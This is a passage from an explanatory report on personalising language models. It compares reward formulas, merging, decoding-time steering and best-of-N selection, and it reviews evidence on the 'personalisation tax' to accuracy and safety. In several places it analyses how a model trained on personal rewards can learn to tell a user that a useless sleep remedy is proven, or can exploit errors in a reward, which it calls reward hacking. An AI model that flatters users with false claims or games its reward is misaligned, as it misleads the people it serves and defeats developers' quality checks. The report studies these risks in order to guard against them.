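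A product can have more than two factors. RLPA, from Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, trains a model through conversations with GPT-4o-mini, which plays a user with a hidden profile and reveals it bit by bit. At every turn the model writes a reply and its best guess at the profile. The reward is

(profile score) + N·R·L·G·F.

The profile score is twice the number of correct details, divided by the number guessed plus the number in the true profile. If the true profile has ten details and the model guesses five and gets four right, the score is 8/15, or 0.53. The five letters in the product stand for whether the reply is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, and each is 1 for yes or 0 for no.

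Multiplying five pass-or-fail conditions means a reply earns a reward only if it meets all of them. If a reply had a 90% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all five 59% of the time. At 50% each, it would do so 3% of the time, and the model would get almost no reward to learn from. A reply that fails one condition scores the same as a reply that fails all five, so the model gets no reward for meeting more conditions until it meets them all.

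Zhao and colleagues also describe a score between 0 and 1 for how well the reply expresses the user's preferences, style and goals, but the product in their printed formula omits it. As printed, the formula gives a personal reward only for guessing who the user is, not for writing a reply that suits them. If the missing score belongs in the product, RLPA's reply reward works like COPE's, with five conditions instead of one. Either way, a poor reply doesn't cancel the profile score, because that score is added to the reply reward.

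RLPA raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score for fitting its replies to the user from 8.0 to 73.4, while DPO on the same model reached 45.3. When the test users had kinds of profile details that were absent from training, RLPA reached 52.7 and DPO 27.3. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies both during training and in these tests. The scores measure only fit, so they don't show whether the five quality conditions worked.

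### Comparing with an unpersonalised answer

Personalising an answer sometimes makes it worse, even for the user it is meant to suit. Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context*, try to teach a model when not to personalise. Their method, PR², lets the model search a user's past questions while it reasons. For instance, if a user asks how many papers a postdoc should expect to publish, the model can search for the user's field and find that it is mathematics.

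For each question the model writes five answers with access to the search tool. The starting model writes one more without it. The same judge scores all six against the user's list of wanted points, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − r₀ − m) / σ,

where r₀ is the score of the unpersonalised answer, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five personalised scores. Amirizaniani and colleagues say this favours personalised answers when they beat the unpersonalised one, and otherwise encourages the model to fall back on answering without a search.

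As printed, the formula does neither. Suppose the five personalised answers score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the unpersonalised answer scores 0.4. Since m is 0.7, an answer gets a positive advantage only if it scores above 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, but the highest possible score is 1. All five advantages are therefore negative, from −4.2 for the worst answer to −1.4 for the best, even though all five answers score higher than the unpersonalised one.

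The formula subtracts the same amount, r₀/σ, from every answer's ordinary GRPO advantage, so the gaps between the answers' advantages stay the same. Over many samples, an equal push against every answer roughly cancels out, because the probabilities must add to 1. Dropping m from the formula would make the signs match the claim, but it would still shift all five answers equally.

The model can learn to skip the search if some of its five answers skip it and score better. Ordinary GRPO already allows this, and subtracting r₀ doesn't change how the answers compare. Adding the unpersonalised answer to the group as a sixth candidate would be more direct. If it scored highest, training would make that kind of answer more likely.

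Yet the subtraction seemed to help. Average LaMP-QA scores for three models were 0.481, 0.526 and 0.495 with it, and 0.439, 0.474 and 0.446 without it. One possible reason is that real training uses only five answers at a time. Lowering the probability of all five shifts probability to answers the model hasn't tried, which may lead it to explore more. Another is that the code differs from the printed formula. Searches became more frequent during training, which is consistent with the model learning to use the search tool but doesn't show that it learned when not to search.

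PARPO's baseline has a similar flaw. The full formula is

b = max(group mean, m_u − γ·s_u),

where m_u is the running average of the user's past personal rewards and γ is a constant. Zhang and colleagues say that this stops the baseline from drifting too far above the user's usual level. Taking the larger of two numbers can't do that. It stops the baseline from falling too low.

Suppose a user's rewards average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and γ is 1. If four attempts score 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the baseline is 0.6 instead of the group's mean of 0.4, and all four get negative advantages. As in PR², this lowers every advantage by the same amount and doesn't change how the attempts rank. PARPO's gain from the user's history therefore more likely came from dividing by s_u than from the baseline, but the experiment removed both together.

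Even if the baseline in PR² worked as intended, it would not protect accuracy, because it compares personalised and unpersonalised answers on the personal score. If a user likes being told that a useless remedy is proven, the false answer scores higher than the unpersonalised one and passes the test. To protect accuracy, the comparison has to use the general reward.

### A floor under the general reward

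A developer can write that requirement into the objective by maximising the average of r_u, minus the KL penalty, while keeping the average of r_g at or above a floor τ. A reasonable choice for τ is the unpersonalised model's average r_g minus a small margin.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier η, which is never negative, to the condition. Training then uses the reward

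r_u + η·r_g,

which is a weighted sum with λ = 1/(1 + η). If η is 0, the general reward has no weight and λ is 1. If η is 1, λ is 0.5, and if η is 4, λ is 0.2. After each batch of answers, the developer updates the multiplier:

new η = max(0, η + k·(τ − average r_g in the batch)),

where k is a small step size. When quality falls below the floor, η rises and the general reward gets more weight. When quality is above the floor, η falls. The developer chooses the lowest acceptable quality, and training finds the personal weight that goes with it.

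For the three sleep-remedy answers, with β = 0.2 and a reference model that writes each equally often, a floor of 0.8 on the average r_g gives η = 1.28, or λ = 0.44. The model then writes the friendly, nearly complete answer 82% of the time, the dry one 15% and the false one 4%. Tripling every personal score raises η to 3.28 and leaves the average r_g at 0.8. With λ fixed at 0.5, the same tripling made the false answer the most common. Developers who can't put their rewards on a common scale may find it most useful that a floor keeps the average r_g steady when the scale of the personal scores changes.

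The condition applies to an average, so the model can meet it with excellent answers to easy questions and poor answers to others. Even in the example, the model still gives the false answer 4% of the time. Separate floors for different kinds of question would help, and a threshold on each answer is safer for errors that must never happen. A floor also doesn't reward quality above it. If training on r_u alone keeps the average r_g above τ, then η drops to zero and quality may fall to the floor. Also keeping some fixed weight on r_g would prevent that.

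As with r_g + w·r_u, the larger total weight also weakens the KL penalty, to an effective β/(1 + η). If the floor is hard to reach, η can grow very large, and the model can then drift far from the reference model and exploit errors in the general reward.

None of the papers on COPE, PARPO, IAP and PR² compares a sum with a product or a floor by training the same model on the same data. IAP and PR² share a benchmark, a judge and one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.457 with IAP and 0.526 with PR². But PR² could search the user's history and IAP could not, and their unpersonalised starting scores also differed, at 0.416 for IAP and 0.378 for PR². The results therefore provide little evidence about how the two rewards compare.

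The closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' maths experiment, in which giving a length reward only for correct answers improved accuracy but let more answers exceed the length limit. If personalisation behaves the same way, a quality threshold would protect accuracy but reduce user fit somewhat. How much it would reduce fit for real users is unknown.

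## Tuning the weight for each user after training

Training with one λ for everybody affects users differently depending on how far their tastes are from the majority's. Suppose most people prefer long answers, so r_g is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Ana's personal scores are the same, and Ben's are reversed. At λ = 0.3, Ana's combined scores are 1 and 0, while Ben's are 0.7 for the long answer and 0.3 for the short one. With β = 0.2 and a reference model that writes both equally often, the closed-form policy gives Ana her preferred answer 99% of the time and gives Ben his only 12% of the time.

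Raising λ to 0.7 would give Ben short answers 88% of the time and change nothing for Ana. But the user who asks about the herbal sleep remedy would get the false answer 51% of the time, up from 6% at λ = 0.3. Under the shrinkage rule, users who have supplied little data also need a smaller λ.

Developers can avoid training a separate model for every user by adjusting the balance after training. They can merge models, steer each word as the model writes it, or choose among finished answers.

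### Merging trained models

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very long list of numbers. If a developer trains two copies of the same model on different rewards, the copies can be averaged number by number:

θ = (1 − λ)·θ_g + λ·θ_u,

where θ_g holds the parameters of the copy trained on the general reward and θ_u those of the copy trained on the personal one. Changing λ then takes some arithmetic but no training.

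Jang and colleagues applied this idea to personalisation in 2023 with Personalized Soups. They trained one model for each preference, such as concise or friendly answers, and merged the models for whichever preferences a user wanted. Ten optional preferences make 1,024 combinations, but the method needs only ten trained models.

A half-and-half merge may not behave like a model trained on a half-and-half reward, because a model's answers don't change in proportion to its parameters. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a Personalized Soups merge that gave equal weight to helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-4 judged the merge more helpful than the base model in 72% of comparisons, but its average score from a helpfulness reward model was −0.72, down from the base model's 1.06, so at least one of these measures must be a poor guide to helpfulness.

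### Inferring the merging weights from choices

Few users could say what share of the total they want each reward to have. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, work it out from choices between outputs. Their method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), needs a library of experts, which are copies of one base model that each trained on a different reward. For summarising radiology reports they used 29 experts, with rewards for qualities such as clinical accuracy and overlap with the radiologist's own summary. The inference has five steps:

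1. The user sees two outputs for the same input and picks one.
2. Every reward function scores both outputs. BPM standardises the scores, takes the difference for each reward, and divides all the differences by the largest one, ignoring signs. This gives a list d with one number between −1 and 1 for each reward.
3. BPM assumes that the user picks the first output with probability σ(w·d/τ). Here w is the list of the user's weights, which cannot be negative and add up to 1, and w·d is the weighted sum of the differences. A larger τ means more erratic choices.
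4. Before seeing any choices, BPM considers all possible weights, with an average of equal weights for every reward. Bayes' rule then makes the weights that better predict the user's choices more probable.
5. The average of w over this updated distribution supplies the merging weights.

If the two rewards are clarity and brevity, a pair with d = (1, −0.5) has a clearer first output and a shorter second one. With τ = 2, a user who cares only about clarity picks the first output 62% of the time, and a user who cares only about brevity picks it 44% of the time. If every split of the weights was equally likely beforehand, picking the first output once raises the estimated weight on clarity from 0.50 to 0.53. Making the same choice ten times in a row raises it to 0.74.

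Dividing by the largest difference solves the problem of scale but discards useful information about how large the differences were. Standardised differences of (2, −1) and (0.02, −0.01) both become (1, −0.5), so a choice between two nearly identical outputs counts as much as a choice between very different ones.

A few comparisons also can't determine 29 weights. Shen and colleagues prove that ten comparisons can provide direct evidence about at most ten of the 28 independent directions in which the weights could vary. In simulations with 10 or 25 comparisons, BPM's uncertainty ranges were on average no narrower than before any comparisons. Even so, models merged after ten comparisons beat an equal merge of all the experts on all three tasks tested.

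With 100 choices per simulated user, BPM beat the equal merge in 92% of comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for short stories. These figures exclude ties and cases where the judge changed its verdict when the order of the two outputs was reversed.

Simpler estimates of the weights often did better than BPM. When Shen and colleagues fitted the same choice model without the starting assumption of equal weights, BPM won only 28%, 45% and 43% of comparisons against the resulting merges. BPM kept its weights closer to equal, which made them vary less from one sample of choices to another, but the judges often preferred merges with more uneven weights. The simulated users had strong, simple tastes, which probably favoured merges that relied heavily on a few experts. Training a separate model on each user's 100 choices with DPO also worked better than BPM, which won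 38%, 8% and 36% of those comparisons.

### Training at the inferred weights

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the inferred weights are useful outside merging. They used weights inferred from 500 choices for each of two simulated readers of radiology summaries. One was a ward clinician who objects to missing findings, and the other was an emergency doctor who wants the most urgent conclusion first, in as few words as possible. For each reader, they trained a new policy on the 29 rewards combined using that reader's weights. They trained a third policy with equal weights.

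| Judge | Against the equal-weight policy | Against the other reader's policy | Against the BPM merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward clinician | 98% | 100% | 59% |
| Emergency doctor | 85% | 98% | 49% |

The weights clearly distinguished the two readers. Retraining brought no clear gain over merging, since the 95% intervals in the last column run from 36% to 77% and from 42% to 56%.

However, one language model played each reader, using the same written description to make the reader's choices and to judge the results. In the only human check, which was on image captions, one of the paper's own authors followed two assigned descriptions in turn and knew the hypothesis. The model's judgments also do not show whether the summaries were clinically safe, because an emergency doctor in a hurry might prefer a summary that leaves out something important.

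BPM divides the whole reward according to the user's choices, so it can give clinical accuracy almost no weight. A developer could prevent this by reserving a fixed share for accuracy and letting the user's choices divide the rest. With 40% reserved, the personal weight λ would be 0.6 for everyone, but the way that 0.6 was divided would differ from user to user.

### Steering the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. PAD, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, adjusts those probabilities while the model writes:

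1. The base model gives every possible next token a probability.
2. PAD keeps the ten most probable tokens.
3. A separate personal reward model scores each of them for a preference that the user has stated in words.
4. PAD adds s times this score to the logarithm of the token's probability, where s is an adjustable strength.
5. The token with the highest total joins the answer, and the process starts again.

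Suppose that after "this remedy is", the model gives "unproven" a probability of 0.6 and "proven" a probability of 0.1, and their personal scores are 0 and 2 respectively. The log probabilities differ by ln 6, or about 1.79, so "proven" scores higher overall once its weighted personal score, 2s, exceeds 1.79. The model therefore writes "unproven" at s = 0.8 and "proven" at s = 1.

The strength s corresponds roughly to a value of λ. If the base model is already the ideal policy for r_g with a KL penalty of β, multiplying each answer's probability by exp(s·r_u) and renormalising gives the ideal policy for r_g + sβ·r_u. This means λ = sβ/(1 + sβ), so with β = 0.2, a strength of 5 gives λ = 0.5. Raising s also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, as adding any multiple of r_u does. The conversion is exact only when whole answers are scored, because scoring a single token requires predicting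 the rest of the answer.

Chen and colleagues varied the strength of steering towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The reward scores rose at first, but beyond some strength the helpfulness and harmlessness scores fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the text had moved too far from the base model's knowledge.

The best strength was 1.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.8 for Gemma-2b and 0.2 for both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. A developer who changes the base model therefore needs to tune the strength again. The method also roughly doubles the time it takes to write an answer.

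### A sweep of the steering strength

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPer*, steer with a small classifier instead of a reward model. It has 160 million parameters and estimates which of six styles a text has, such as elementary, concise or playful. For a wanted style c, the probability of each next token becomes proportional to

p(token) · p(c | text so far, including the token)^α.

At α = 0 the classifier has no effect. Suppose a user wants an elementary explanation. The base model gives a technical word a probability of 0.30 and a plain word 0.10, and the classifier gives the elementary style a probability of 0.05 after the technical word and 0.60 after the plain one. The two words become equally likely at α = 0.44. At α = 0.8 the plain word is about 2.4 times as likely as the technical one.

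One pass through the classifier covers every possible next token, so the steering adds little computing time. CLIPer combines styles by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own α. This assumes the styles are independent. If two overlap, CLIPer counts the shared part twice.

Su and colleagues compared CLIPer with a model that was simply told the wanted style in its prompt. These are CLIPer's average win rates over the six styles on two sets of prompts, as judged by reward models:

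| α | AlpacaEval | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 52% | 48% |

The win-rate curve is nearly flat on AlpacaEval, but on UltraFeedback it rises by 11 points and then drops by 6. On a third set, Koala, the win rate was 47 to 49% up to α = 0.5 and 54% at 0.8 and 1.0. Each UltraFeedback figure appears to come from about 300 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 points. The 11-point rise is therefore probably real, but the 6-point drop could be noise.

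At α = 0.05 the classifier hardly changes the probabilities, yet CLIPer was already close to the prompted model. CLIPer's prompt probably described the style too. If so, the sweep measures only what the classifier adds to prompting. Six PhD students compared the two models on 50 questions and preferred CLIPer 65% of the time on average, with individual rates ranging from 48% to 90%.

The sweep doesn't measure loss of quality. When GPT-4o-mini served as the judge, it was instructed to consider only style and to ignore correctness and helpfulness. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the layers of the TCP/IP model, which describes how computers communicate. The concise answer correctly lists four layers, while the elementary answer compares the model to a cake and lists the seven layers of a different model. A judge of style alone could prefer the elementary answer despite its error.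 The example doesn't show that steering caused the error, because there is no unsteered answer to compare it with.

Merging may work less well as the number of preferences grows. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, CLIPer won 41% of the time against a model fine-tuned for a single style. Against Personalized Soups merges, it won 47% of the time when users wanted two styles and 57% when they wanted three.

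### Choosing among N samples

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Once each answer has been scored with r_g and r_u, the developer can change λ and choose again without generating new answers.

A larger N selects more strongly for high reward. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 responses averages about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 64 about 2.3. The KL divergence from the original model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for N = 64. Raising N therefore has a similar effect to lowering β in training.

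Selecting the highest-scoring sample can make a rare bad answer common. Suppose the model writes the false answer about the sleep remedy 1% of the time, and λ = 0.7, so the false answer has the highest combined score. With one sample, the user gets the false answer 1% of the time. With 64 samples, the user gets it 47% of the time, because that is how often it appears at least once among the 64.

A purely general reward, by contrast, fails to find the answers that suit the user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* tested this on nine datasets of personalised writing, including headlines, long answers and explanations of recommendations. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote up to 64 candidates for each prompt, and four general reward models, which had the user's profile as input, chose among them. The paper measured fit to the user by word overlap with a text the user had written.

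As N grew, the general reward models' choices got no better or got worse on the writing and question-answering tasks, and improved slowly on explanations of recommendations. On long answers, even the best reward model never did better than taking a single sample. Always picking the candidate with the highest overlap gave steady gains up to N = 64. The general reward models achieved at most 23% of that gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

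The available gain is probably smaller than it looks, because with 64 candidates, one will share more words with the user's text by luck without suiting the user any better. But luck does not explain why a small scoring network trained on the overlap scores beat the general reward models on all nine datasets. The network also chose better candidates under a second measure of word overlap that it had not trained on.

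### When personal reward models fail

Personal reward models don't always improve with more samples either. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, explain this with an approximate formula:

average fit of the chosen answer ≈ μ + ρ·σ·k·√(ln N).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of fit among the candidates, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true fit, and k is a constant. More samples improve fit if ρ is positive, have no effect on it if ρ is zero, and reduce it if ρ is negative.

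Zhang and He tested separate reward models for users with unusually long writing histories, again measuring fit by word overlap. On product reviews, these models' scores correlated slightly better with fit on average than those of a shared model trained on everyone (0.43 against 0.40), but the personal models chose worse answers. For 25% of the users, the personal model was little use for choosing because it gave nearly the same score to every answer, a problem the shared model had for no users.

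A model can also rank the candidates for a prompt the wrong way round. On the task of writing titles for academic papers, the correlation was negative on 46% of prompts for the shared model and 37% for the personal ones. Zhang and He call this reward hacking, which normally means exploiting errors in a reward. But scores unrelated to fit would correlate negatively on about half of prompts by chance, so the 46% may just mean that the shared model had learned very little.

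To combine the two problems, let a be the share of users with nearly constant scores and b the share of prompts with a negative correlation. The effective correlation is then

(1 − a) · [(1 − b)·ρ₊ − b·|ρ₋|],

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on the good and bad prompts. With a = 0.25, b = 0.4, ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = −0.3, it is only 0.09. Cutting a to 0 and b to 0.1 raises it to 0.33, so the same number of samples brings more than three times the gain.

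Zhang and He reduce both problems by training the reward model to predict a variance as well as a score. Its loss for one answer is

½·log v + (y − m)²/(2v),

where y is the true fit, m the predicted score and v the predicted variance. An answer whose fit is hard to predict gets a large v, so it has less influence on m. With 30 samples, this version closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between random choice and perfect choice on five tasks. It was the only reward model tested whose choices kept improving as N grew. Since the users were those with the longest histories, the method might do worse for people who have written little.

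### How well general scores predict personal fit

*Personalized RewardBench* measures more directly how well a general reward predicts fit to the user. Its questions and each user's list of wanted points come from LaMP-QA. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covers the points and another designed to avoid them. The benchmark then tested whether reward models picked the first answer without access to the user's history.

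The weakest general reward model did no better than guessing on one subject, and even the best model stayed below 76%. General quality therefore partly predicts personal fit, as the overlap between the two rewards would suggest.

The test probably overstates this connection. Human raters gave the first answers about 4.9 out of 5 for covering the user's points and the second answers about 1.5. But they also rated the second answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so a reward model could often pick the right answer by quality alone. The gap in fit is also much wider than it would be between ordinary samples from one model. A general reward that makes mistakes on such clear pairs is unlikely to find the best fit among 64 similar answers.

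### Who sets the weight

Another option is to let the user choose among the answers. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) proposes UserAlign, which generates a fixed pool of 20 to 40 responses and shows the user two at a time. It assumes the user never chooses by mistake, so it rules out every description of the user's taste that conflicts with any choice. It stops when no other response in the pool could be better than the selected one by more than a set margin. This reduces the number of questions, but one careless click can rule out the right description. The selection uses no general reward, so a developer who wants a minimum quality has to remove bad responses from the pool beforehand.

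The designs therefore give control to different people:

| Design | What the user provides | Who or what sets the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | Preferences or weights | The user, or the developer on the user's behalf |
| BPM | Choices between outputs | The algorithm |
| PAD | A description of the preference | The developer, through s |
| CLIPer | A choice of styles | The developer, through α |
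| Best-of-N with a combined reward | Past choices or writing | The developer, through λ and N |
| UserAlign | Choices within the pool | The user |

Developers could also let users set s, α or λ with a slider. Users can easily see when an answer becomes shorter or friendlier, but they may not notice when it becomes less accurate. The user who believes in the sleep remedy would have good reason to turn the slider up.

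An algorithm that tunes λ to maximise a user's approval has the same problem. Approval measures r_u, and the average r_u rises with λ, so with an accurate personal reward the algorithm would always end at λ = 1. It needs a second criterion, such as a minimum average r_g. Each user could then have the largest λ that meets it. Ana could have λ = 1, while the user who asks about the sleep remedy would get a lower value.

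For Ben, the result depends on what r_g measures. If it comes from pooled choices, it scores his short answers 0, and a floor of 0.8 would force the model to give him long answers at least 80% of the time. If r_g checks only correctness and both the short and long answers are correct, Ben could have λ = 1 as well.

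## Effects on reasoning, factual accuracy and general ability

Setting λ = 1, which puts all the weight on the personalised reward, is harmless only if fitting a model to a user's taste leaves its other abilities intact. In 2025, Dong and colleagues tested whether personalisation reduces these abilities and found that it does, an effect known as a personalisation tax. Later estimates of its size differ, partly because some researchers retrained the model on users' choices while others only added facts about the user to the prompt.

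### The personalisation tax in reward models

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting users' choices on P-SOUPS, Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM. Two of them, an unmodified existing reward model and a shared one trained on everyone's choices, did not personalise. The simplest personalised method trained a separate reward model for each user. Another put the user's ID in the prompt, and a third was the reward-model version of P-RLHF. A retrieval method gave a language model three of the user's past choices on similar prompts. Variational preference learning (VPL) infers a compact summary of a user's preferences from a sample of their choices. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains on many users so that it can predict a new user's choices from a few examples.

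With the most training data, P-RLHF predicted 88% of choices correctly on PersonalLLM, 86% on P-SOUPS and 68% on TL;DR. Separate models reached 86%, 80% and 62%, and the shared model reached 74%, 49% and 64%. Retrieval stayed close to 50% on all three. GPO did best with new users on PersonalLLM, where it reached 83% accuracy with 30 comparisons, compared with 74% for the shared model.

These averages include one simulated user in PersonalLLM whose choices matched the majority vote only 33% of the time. The shared model predicted 35% of this user's choices, which is worse than guessing. A separate model reached 71% and GPO 81%, but GPO fell below 50% for two other users. P-RLHF reached only 57%, although it scored at least 83% for each of the other seven users. VPL's figures for all eight users are identical to the shared model's, so either VPL learned nothing about individuals or the table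 contains a copying error. A developer who picks a method by its average accuracy could therefore serve an unusual user badly.

To measure side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already handled safety and reasoning well and fine-tuned it on users' choices. They tested it on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The table gives each model's accuracy on the users' own choices, followed by the percentage of RewardBench pairs it ranked correctly.

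| Fine-tuning | Users' choices | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51–65 | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| PersonalLLM, shared model | 73 | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 77 | 88 | 83 | 94 |
| TL;DR, shared model | 63 | 87 | 83 | 95 |
| TL;DR, separate models | 65 | 93 | 84 | 97 |
| P-SOUPS, shared model | 49 | 70 | 58 | 65 |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 66 | 82 | 77 | 76 |

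The paper reports a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. The table shows smaller losses for separate models. On P-SOUPS, they lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, and only their chat score fell by 20. The table's scores appear to be averages over users, so the 20% figure may describe the worst-affected users.

The shared model, trained on everyone's pooled choices, did worse than the separate personalised models on every one of these tests. On P-SOUPS, where opposed users' choices cancel out, it learned nothing useful about preferences and still lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning. Much of the "personalisation tax" therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on these datasets, rather than from personalisation itself.

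On TL;DR, the separate models lost no ability, but they predicted their users' choices no better than the starting model, which already got 65% right. Because the labellers mostly agree, this result doesn't show that a model can learn someone's taste without losing ability.

The separate models trained on the personal signal alone, which is λ = 1 in this report's terms. They show the effect at that end of the scale for these models and datasets, but the experiment tested no intermediate values. They also fitted their users less closely than the best separate models in the main comparison (66% against 80% on P-SOUPS), and a closer fit might have caused a larger loss. Both datasets that showed a loss use simulated users.

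A reward model scores answers but does not write them. A language model trained on a reward that ranks maths answers badly may therefore keep its skill at maths if the KL penalty is strong or the training prompts contain no maths. If the penalty is weak, the language model could learn to exploit the reward's errors and lose more skill than the reward model's ranking accuracy would suggest.

### Training language models on personal choices

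In *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played 50 famous people and picked each one's favourite from four candidate answers to a question. Human annotators agreed with its picks 78% of the time. The researchers then trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with DPO on 100 comparisons per person. Each prompt began with a description of the person's background and preferences, which GPT-4 had inferred from some of their choices without being given the person's name.

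A filter kept only candidate answers that a general reward model scored about equally. The training data therefore contained few examples in which better personal fit came with lower general quality.

Scores on reasoning tests, which covered school science and everyday physical common sense, fell for every persona tested, including AI professors. Scores on general tasks varied by up to 10% between personas. Factuality and safety improved for all personas, and Tang and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 chose the preferred answers. If they are right, preferences chosen by real people might not produce the same gains.

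When the researchers left the description of the person out of the prompt, the trained model scored almost the same as the original model, so training had done little lasting damage. Developers can therefore avoid most of the drop in scores by leaving the description out when a question has an objective answer.

In two experiments with reinforcement learning, training also left general knowledge largely intact. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) measured accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU before and after personalised training. Qwen3-8B changed by at most 0.06 points across the tasks, and the smaller Gemma-2B lost between 0.35% and 0.60%. The model trained with COPE kept its scores on three general benchmarks. But MMLU questions contain no information about a user, so they can't be used to detect errors that appear only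 when the model adapts its answer to someone.

### Rewarding the same facts for everyone

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, tried to train such errors away. They wanted a model to vary its style between social groups while giving everyone the same correct answer. Eight copies of the model answer the same question, each for a user from a different group. Another model compares the answers and points out factual disagreements, and the copies then revise them, for up to four rounds. Each answer earns

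truth + p·preference − c·|truth − average truth|.

The truth score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, averaged over all eight copies. The preference score measures how well the style suits the user. The weight p works like w in r_g + w·r_u.

The last term penalises disagreement, even when the answer that differs is correct. Suppose seven of eight copies give the same wrong answer. Leaving style aside, the eighth gets a reward of 1 − 0.875c if it is right and 0 if it repeats the mistake. If c is above about 1.14, repeating the mistake gets the higher reward. The paper gives no values for p or c.

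The model then learns to imitate the recorded answers, with more weight on those with higher rewards. The training objective also includes the logarithm of each group's total reward. A logarithm rises fastest at low values, so improving the worst-served group counts most. On StereoSet, a test of social stereotyping, removing this term cut accuracy for the worst-served group from 77% to 61%.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on 120 invented users. The prompt either described only the user or also spelled out the style they wanted. These are the percentages of correct answers:

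| Test | Original, user only | Original, style stated | TriAlign, user only | TriAlign, style stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 47.7 | 32.8 | 51.1 | 46.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 76.7 | 75.2 | 80.5 | 83.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.2 | 73.0 | 79.8 | 85.3 |

Explicitly stating the style lowered the original model's score on competition maths by 15 points but raised its TruthfulQA score by 6. TriAlign recovered nearly all of the loss in maths, and it didn't do so by ignoring the user, since it matched the stated style on the maths problems slightly more often than the original model did (69.9% against 69.1%).

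The maths test has only 30 problems, so TriAlign's lead of 3.4 points in the first condition amounts to about one problem. Its lead of 14 points when the prompt stated a style is more convincing. Training on questions with known answers could explain some of the improvement, but ordinary fine-tuning in the same study lowered the first maths score to 39.4%.

The researchers removed the disagreement penalty and the logarithm in turn, and accuracy fell each time. The study shows that a model can score well on both truth and style, but it does not show how the balance between them matters, because the researchers did not vary p.

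### Factual errors caused by the prompt

Including a user preference with a question can also make a model less accurate, even without retraining. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, gave fourteen models multiple-choice questions with and without a user preference, such as a liking for concise answers. Their benchmark, PERG, measures a "breakage rate", the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the preference but incorrectly with it. The rate was 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B and 26% for the much smaller Mistral-7B.

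Breakage is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when a preference is added, so it ignores any gains. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and adding a preference makes it get four of those wrong but four others right, its accuracy is still 80% while its breakage rate is 5%. Some breakage also comes from formatting, because the models had to name a lettered option and did so less reliably when the prompt contained a preference.

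Preferences irrelevant to the question did about as much harm as relevant ones. For Llama-70B, the breakage rate was 5.5% with an irrelevant preference and 5.6% with a relevant one. An irrelevant preference gives the model no reason to choose a wrong answer, so some of the damage probably comes from the extra text in the prompt.

In Okite and colleagues' method, the model first answers without seeing the preference, and a second step edits that answer to suit the user. This cut Llama-70B's breakage rate to about 1% with either kind of preference.

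Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar two-step method on competition maths, with less encouraging results. When the prompt stated a style, the method's accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 32.8% for the original model, but only 18% of its answers matched that style, compared with 69% for the original model. Editing may work well for a request such as "be brief" and less well when the user needs a different line of explanation.

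Personalisation can reduce accuracy even when the model is told the user's preferences. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) turned ten existing benchmarks into conversations with simulated users who had preferences about matters such as jargon, analogies and emotional support. The 21 models tested averaged 65.2% accuracy with no personalisation, 61.8% when the prompt listed the user's preferences and 60.1% when the models had to ask about them. About two thirds of the total loss therefore occurred without any extra conversation.

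Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME problems but rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning on maths limits models to a narrow set of solution methods, which fail when a user needs a different approach, such as a novice who needs a solution without calculus. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Instructions about style could also have shortened the working or distracted the models, as the irrelevant preferences in PERG seem to have done.

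The lost accuracy did not reliably bring a better fit either. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29%), answers written after questioning the user suited that user worse than generic answers did. On average, the models asked only about one or two questions, although they had five turns. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models were more robust than smaller ones in PERG, so current models may lose less accuracy.

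### When a user's history displaces the facts

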